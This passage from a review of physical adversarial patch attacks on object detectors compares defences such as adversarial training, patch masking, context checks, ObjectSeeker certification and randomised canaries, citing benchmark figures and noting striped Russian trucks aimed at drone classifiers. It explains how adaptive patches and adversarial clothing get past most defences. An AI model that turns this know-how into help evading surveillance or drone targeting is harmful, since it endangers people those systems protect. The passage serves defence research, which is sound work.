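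The clearest case of deliberate use is from the war in Ukraine, though the patterns probably aren't optimised. In 2026, Russian forces began painting black and white stripes on military trucks. Experts quoted in RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* believe the stripes are meant to confuse the image recognition of Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, explains that the trucks no longer look like the pictures a classifier was trained on. Unlike an optimised patch, stripes require no access to a model, but the people painting them also have no loss function with which to check whether they work.

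No published figures show whether the stripes have saved any trucks. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, told RFE/RL only that Russian forces keep testing new camouflage and that Ukraine keeps adapting. Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to work for a short time, until the other side retrains its model on thousands of pictures of painted trucks.

The rest of the weapon system may also cancel the effect. Brave1's spokesman says a human authorises every strike, and a striped truck is easy for a person to recognise. Business Standard's *Russia's plan to 'dazzle' AI drones, algorithms to protect ground systems* adds that the paint may make the trucks easier to spot in open country and may do little against drones with thermal cameras.

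Tests with printed patches also suggest that overhead object detectors are difficult to attack. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, tested patches in a desert against detectors trained on aerial and satellite images. The attacks were far harder there than in earlier studies, and the report concludes that the real-world threat may be overstated. Du and colleagues had more success, but they had trained on photographs of the site itself, which an army on the move wouldn't have.

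## How much do defences raise the attacker's cost?

A defence can be useful without stopping every attack, as long as it forces the attacker to use a larger pattern, learn more about the system, make more queries or accept a more conspicuous result. Most research on defences concerns image classifiers. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, compare eleven surveys, including their own, and only two of them cover object detectors. The main defences for detectors each assume some limit on the attacker:

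| Defence | How it works | Assumed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attacked images | the detector learns from attacked images with correct boxes | the attack resembles those used in training |
| Masking | a program finds the patch and blanks or smooths it before detection | the patch is fairly small and looks unlike the rest of the scene |
| Context check | a second model tests whether each detection fits its surroundings | the attack leaves the surroundings at odds with the false result |
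| Certified masking | the detector also runs on copies of the image with different parts covered | a stated number of patches, up to a stated size, that leave part of the object visible |

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training means attacking the model while it learns and teaching it the correct answer each time. This takes a lot of computation with patches, because a single patch can take thousands of steps to optimise and can sit almost anywhere in the image. *IPG* (2025) describes making a new patch at every step of a detector's training as impractical, and warns that models trained this way tend to resist only the patches they saw in training.

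Zhang and colleagues knew of no adversarial training method designed for detectors under physical attack, although the REAP benchmark of road signs includes an adversarially trained baseline. They therefore tested a Faster R-CNN trained to resist faint noise of at most 4/255 per pixel. On computer-rendered people in adversarial clothes, its AP was 62.65%, against 0.03% for an ordinary Faster R-CNN, so some of the resistance to noise carried over to large patterns. It also did slightly better on harmless random patterns (93.72% against 88.52%), but this isn't a full test of accuracy on clean images. Adversarial training doesn't add to the detector's running time.

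These clothes had been designed against the ordinary detector. When the researchers designed a pattern against the trained one, its AP fell to 5.97%.

### Finding and masking the patch

Masking defences differ mainly in how they find the patch. SAC and NAPGuard use networks trained on examples of patches. LGS smooths areas where the colours change abruptly, and Jedi looks for areas with unusually irregular pixels. NutNet uses a generative model to find areas that don't look like normal images, and PAD uses a large segmentation model, which divides an image into its parts.

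The broadest comparison is *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, from August 2025, which tested nine such defences on 11 detectors with 94 different patches. The first two columns below show its results for detecting people under hiding attacks. The last column comes from Zhang and colleagues and shows how well a defended Faster R-CNN found people in harmless, randomly patterned clothes. All figures are AP in percent:

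| Defence | Average under attack | Worst case under attack | Harmless random clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | – | 88.5 |
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 | – |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 | – |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 | 87.4 |
| LGS | 71.6 | 29.6 | 89.2 |
| SAC | 60.9 | 20.6 | 48.5 |
| Jedi | 58.9 | 19.0 | 88.7 |

The best defences more than double the average AP, but AP is much lower in the worst cases. SAC also makes detection much worse when there is no attack, apparently because it mistakes patterned clothing for a patch and blanks out the person. Some other defences are far too slow for live video. PAD takes around 30 seconds per image, compared with about 44 milliseconds for SAC and about 71 for NutNet.

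These defences often work much worse on unfamiliar data. Cao and colleagues took PAD and NAPGuard, both trained on the INRIA pedestrian photographs, and tested them on high-resolution datasets. PAD often missed the patch or found only a small part of it, and sometimes blanked out buildings, so the attack succeeded about as often as before or more often. NAPGuard's AP for finding the patch fell by half. In the benchmark's own tests with printed patches, several other defences overtook PAD because it tended to mistake people for patches.

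Defences can also fail against kinds of attack that were absent from their training data. In *Fight Fire with Fire*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2023) tested how well several defences flag attacked images. SAC had an F1 score of 0.83 on the kinds of attack in its training data and 0.04 on other kinds. They were testing rivals to their own method, but the 2025 benchmark found the same weakness. Retraining SAC on the benchmark's wider range of patches partly fixed it, raising AP from 4.2% to 71.3% against one kind of patch that was still absent from the training data.

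The benchmark also reports that natural-looking patches are hard to defend against, because most defences raise the AP only slightly. However, these patches are weak to begin with. Against one called GNAP, the detectors had an AP of 73.5% undefended and 81.3% with NAPGuard. Against a conspicuous patch called T-SEA, NAPGuard raised the AP from 36.6% to 79.2%, a much larger gain that still left the AP slightly lower than with GNAP. With most of the defences, people carrying natural-looking patches were easier to detect than people carrying conspicuous ones.

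### Checking the context

A context check flags objects that are unusual for their surroundings, such as a speed-limit sign in the middle of a junction, where a stop sign is more usual. In *ADC*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2021) attacked a version in which the defender trains one small network per class to compress and reconstruct a numerical description of an object's surroundings. If the network for "speed limit" reconstructs the description badly, the surroundings are unusual for that class, and the system raises an alarm. The alarm threshold was set so that 10% of clean images caused a false alarm, a rate that would produce very frequent false alarms on video.

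Yin and colleagues report how often each attack fools the detector, and how often the successful ones also pass the check. Multiplying the two rates gives the overall success on the VOC benchmark:

| Goal | No check | Attacker ignores the check | Attacker allows for the check | Same, changing only the target object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel an object | 97.0% | 19.3% | 80.2% | 59.2% |
| Hide an object | 98.6% | 29.7% | 86.0% | 79.2% |
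| Create a false object | 90.5% | 39.5% | 65.7% | 32.9% |

The check stops most attacks that ignore it but far fewer of those that take it into account. Attackers didn't need the defender's model, as they achieved success rates of 81%, 74% and 66% by training their own copy of the whole system on similar data.

All of these attacks added faint noise to image files. The attack in the last column is the closest to a sticker on an object, and the check may offer more protection against it. In one example, an attack with access to the whole image made the detector label a car as a "TV monitor" and part of the car park as a table, which made the monitor more plausible. A sticker on the car could less easily change the label given to the car park. But some of the drop in the last column must come from having fewer pixels to change, and the study gives no figures for this restricted attack without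 the check.

### What a certificate guarantees

Certified defences come with a proof that no patch within stated limits can cause a specified failure, even if the attacker knows everything about the system. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) proves this for hiding attacks with a single patch.

Their program draws k evenly spaced vertical lines and k horizontal ones across the image. For each line, it makes two copies of the image, each with a different side of the line covered, for a total of 4k copies. With k = 30, the detector runs 121 times, including once on the original image. If any line misses the patch, one of that line's two copies covers the patch completely, so the attacker can't influence the detector's output for that copy.

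The program then drops a box from a copy if a box with the same label in the original image covers more than a fraction τ of it, because the two probably show the same object. It merges the remaining boxes into the output.

Suppose a person's true box has an area of 20,000 pixels and the patch is on the left side of the body. In a copy with the left side covered, the detector still finds the person and returns a box of 14,000 pixels, 12,000 on the true box and 2,000 beside it. The attacker can't change this box, but can try to get it dropped by creating a false "person" box in the original image. With τ = 0.6, the false box has to cover more than 8,400 pixels of the good one. At most 2,000 of these can lie beside the person, so it must also cover more than 6,400 pixels of the true box:

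(0.6 × 14,000 − 2,000) / 20,000 = 0.32.

Some "person" box in the output will cover at least 32% of the true box, whatever the attacker does with a patch in this position. The evaluator repeats the calculation for every position the patch could take, and certifies the person if this guaranteed coverage is above a chosen minimum each time.

A box that covers 32% of a person and nothing else satisfies the guarantee, but its IoU is 0.32, so standard scoring would still count the person as missed. A box around the entire image would also satisfy it. The attacker can still create false objects or add a second, wrong label to the person. There is no certificate if the patch is larger than stated, if there are several patches, or if the detector can't recognise the person from the part left uncovered. The calculation needs the clean image and the true box, so it can score a test set but can't certify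 new frames of a video.

The certificates cover small patches. Xiang and colleagues report that an earlier method, DetectorGuard, certified about 30% of objects on VOC and 10% on COCO against a single patch that covers 1% of the image and is far from the object. In a 416 × 416 image, that is a square about 42 pixels wide. ObjectSeeker certified roughly two to six times as many objects. It runs without knowing the patch's size, but certifying an object always requires a stated size. *CertMask* (2025), a certified method that needs less computation, leaves unknown patch sizes to future work.

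Xiang and colleagues report that ObjectSeeker lowers the detector's performance on clean images by about 1%. Feng and colleagues used it to flag attacks and found that it raised false alarms on 28.2% of clean images. The two figures measure different things, since a single surplus box could be enough to flag an image. Feng and colleagues also measured running times of 1.4 to 5 seconds per image, as expected given that ObjectSeeker runs the detector many times.

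Against an attack that ignores the defence, the best uncertified methods do better than ObjectSeeker, though some do worse. In the 2025 benchmark's single-patch test on YOLOv3, ObjectSeeker raised the AP from 32.2% to 69.2%, compared with 87.4% for NutNet and 61.9% for SAC. But NutNet's figure applies only to the patch tested, whereas a certificate covers every patch within its limits.

### When the attacker knows the defence

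Attackers train an ordinary patch to hide an object from the undefended detector, and an adaptive patch to hide it from the whole defended system, including the step that masks suspicious areas before detection. The best adaptive patch is at least as strong as any patch made without knowledge of the defence, so testing with ordinary patches gives only an upper limit on the protection. Certified results don't have this limitation because their proofs cover attackers who know the defence.

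The 2025 benchmark found that adaptive attacks easily got past SAC but had little effect on PAD. It attributes this to PAD's segmentation model, which makes useful gradients hard to compute. DIFFender held up better than NutNet because its output is partly random. PAD and DIFFender make a strong patch harder to find, but a better search might still find one. According to the benchmark, an attacker can evade Jedi by making a patch less irregular, but this also weakens the patch.

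The October 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues tested a defence called FNC, which caps unusually strong signals inside the network because patches tend to produce them. With patches of the usual size, the undefended Faster R-CNN had an AP of 37.3%, while the defended one stayed above 53%, even against adaptive patches, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. When the patches were 1.5 times as wide, the defended detector did no better against adaptive patches than the undefended one did against ordinary ones. On a person with a box of 100 × 300 pixels, that increase takes the patch from 13% of the box to 30%. Ordinary patches left the defended detector's AP above 60% at every size tested, so the attacker needed both the extra area and knowledge of the defence.

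Zhang and colleagues then turned to real clothes. They made one set against the undefended detector and another against three versions at once: the undefended detector, the adversarially trained one, and the one with FNC. Two people wore the clothes and turned in a circle in front of a camera. The table shows the share of frames in which Faster R-CNN missed the wearer:

| Defence | What it does | Clothes made against the undefended detector | Clothes made against three versions |
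|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Adversarial training | trains on faint noise | 5.5% | 64.8% |
| IDBD | masks irregular areas | 25.0% | 69.5% |
| UDF | adds a trained frame around the image | 72.7% | 81.3% |
| LGS | smooths abrupt changes | 28.1% | 82.8% |
| Jedi | masks irregular areas | 78.9% | 87.5% |
| APE | finds and caps strong signals | 92.2% | 94.5% |
| SAC | finds patches with a trained network | 96.1% | 96.1% |
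| NAPGuard | finds patches with a trained network | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| FNC | caps strong signals | 95.3% | 98.4% |

The second set of clothes beat all nine defences in most frames, although the researchers had used only two of the nine to make it. With the wearer facing the camera, it succeeded in over 80% of frames whatever the defence. It succeeded exactly as often against SAC and NAPGuard as with no defence, so they probably never recognised the clothes as a patch. Jedi's result shows that its good performance in the benchmark doesn't extend to patterns this large. Jedi had done better against rendered clothes than real ones, which the researchers attributed to imperfect rendering.

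Every rate in the table is a multiple of 1/128, which suggests 128 frames per test. The frames come from videos of only two people, so differences of a few points mean little. The study also gives no physical results for ordinary clothes, but the gap between 5.5% and 64.8% is too large for either problem to explain.

### Randomised defences

Defenders can respond by making the defence unpredictable. Feng and colleagues paste small patterns into the image near places where the detector finds a possible person but scores it too low to report. One kind, the canary, shows an object such as a zebra, which the detector recognises in a normal scene but tends to miss near an adversarial patch. If the detector misses the canary, the system raises an alarm. The other kind, the woodpecker, counteracts the patch so that the detector reports the hidden person again. Together, the two take roughly 0.05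 to 0.14 seconds per image and raise false alarms on 5.5% of clean images.

They then made adaptive patches for 488 images, using YOLOv8 and assuming that the attacker knows every canary and woodpecker in use:

| Defence | Images on which the attack got past | Attacker's computing time |
|---|---|---|
| One canary in a fixed place | 338 | 381 hours |
| One of three canaries, in one of two places | 0 | 906 hours |
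| One woodpecker in a fixed place | 228 | 333 hours |
| A woodpecker in one of two places | 0 | 434 hours |

A very small amount of randomness thus stopped every attack. If attacks beat the woodpecker in each position 47% of the time, independently, they would beat both on about 106 of the 488 images. The zeros could mean that a patch that works against one position tends to fail against the other, or that the search for patches was too weak. Nobody outside the team has tested the defence with a better search. The zeros may also leave out partial successes, because Feng and colleagues describe complete evasion as beating every possible arrangement. A patch that beats half of the arrangements would still get past a single random check half the time. It would do worse on video, where the system can choose a new arrangement in every frame.

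An attacker could also try to lower the person's score so far that the program finds no place to put a canary. In a test on 40 images, this required patches averaging 105% of the object's area, up from 22%. Feng and colleagues consider such patches impractical, but they didn't test their method against adversarial clothes, which cover most of the body.

### Which budgets rise

Whether the attacker knows about a defence makes the largest measured difference to how well it works. Adversarial training cut the success rate of adversarial clothes from 96% to 5% when the attacker didn't know about it, but only to 77% when the attacker designed the clothes against it. However, an attacker may not need to know which defence is in use, since clothes designed against two defences also beat seven others.

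The required increase in area ranges from 2.25 times (to cancel the benefit of FNC) to almost five times (to keep canaries out of the image). How much this hinders the attacker depends on the object. A road sign has little room for a larger sticker, while clothes offer a large area that people expect to be patterned.

Masking defences find strong, colourful patches most easily, but the natural-looking patches that escape them hide far fewer people, even from an undefended detector.

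None of these studies counted queries. Randomised defences should force an attacker to make more of them, because the detector can give different outputs for the same image, but how many more is unknown. A monitor that looks for series of similar queries, like the one described earlier for image classifiers, doesn't help against an attacker who computes the pattern on a private copy of the detector.
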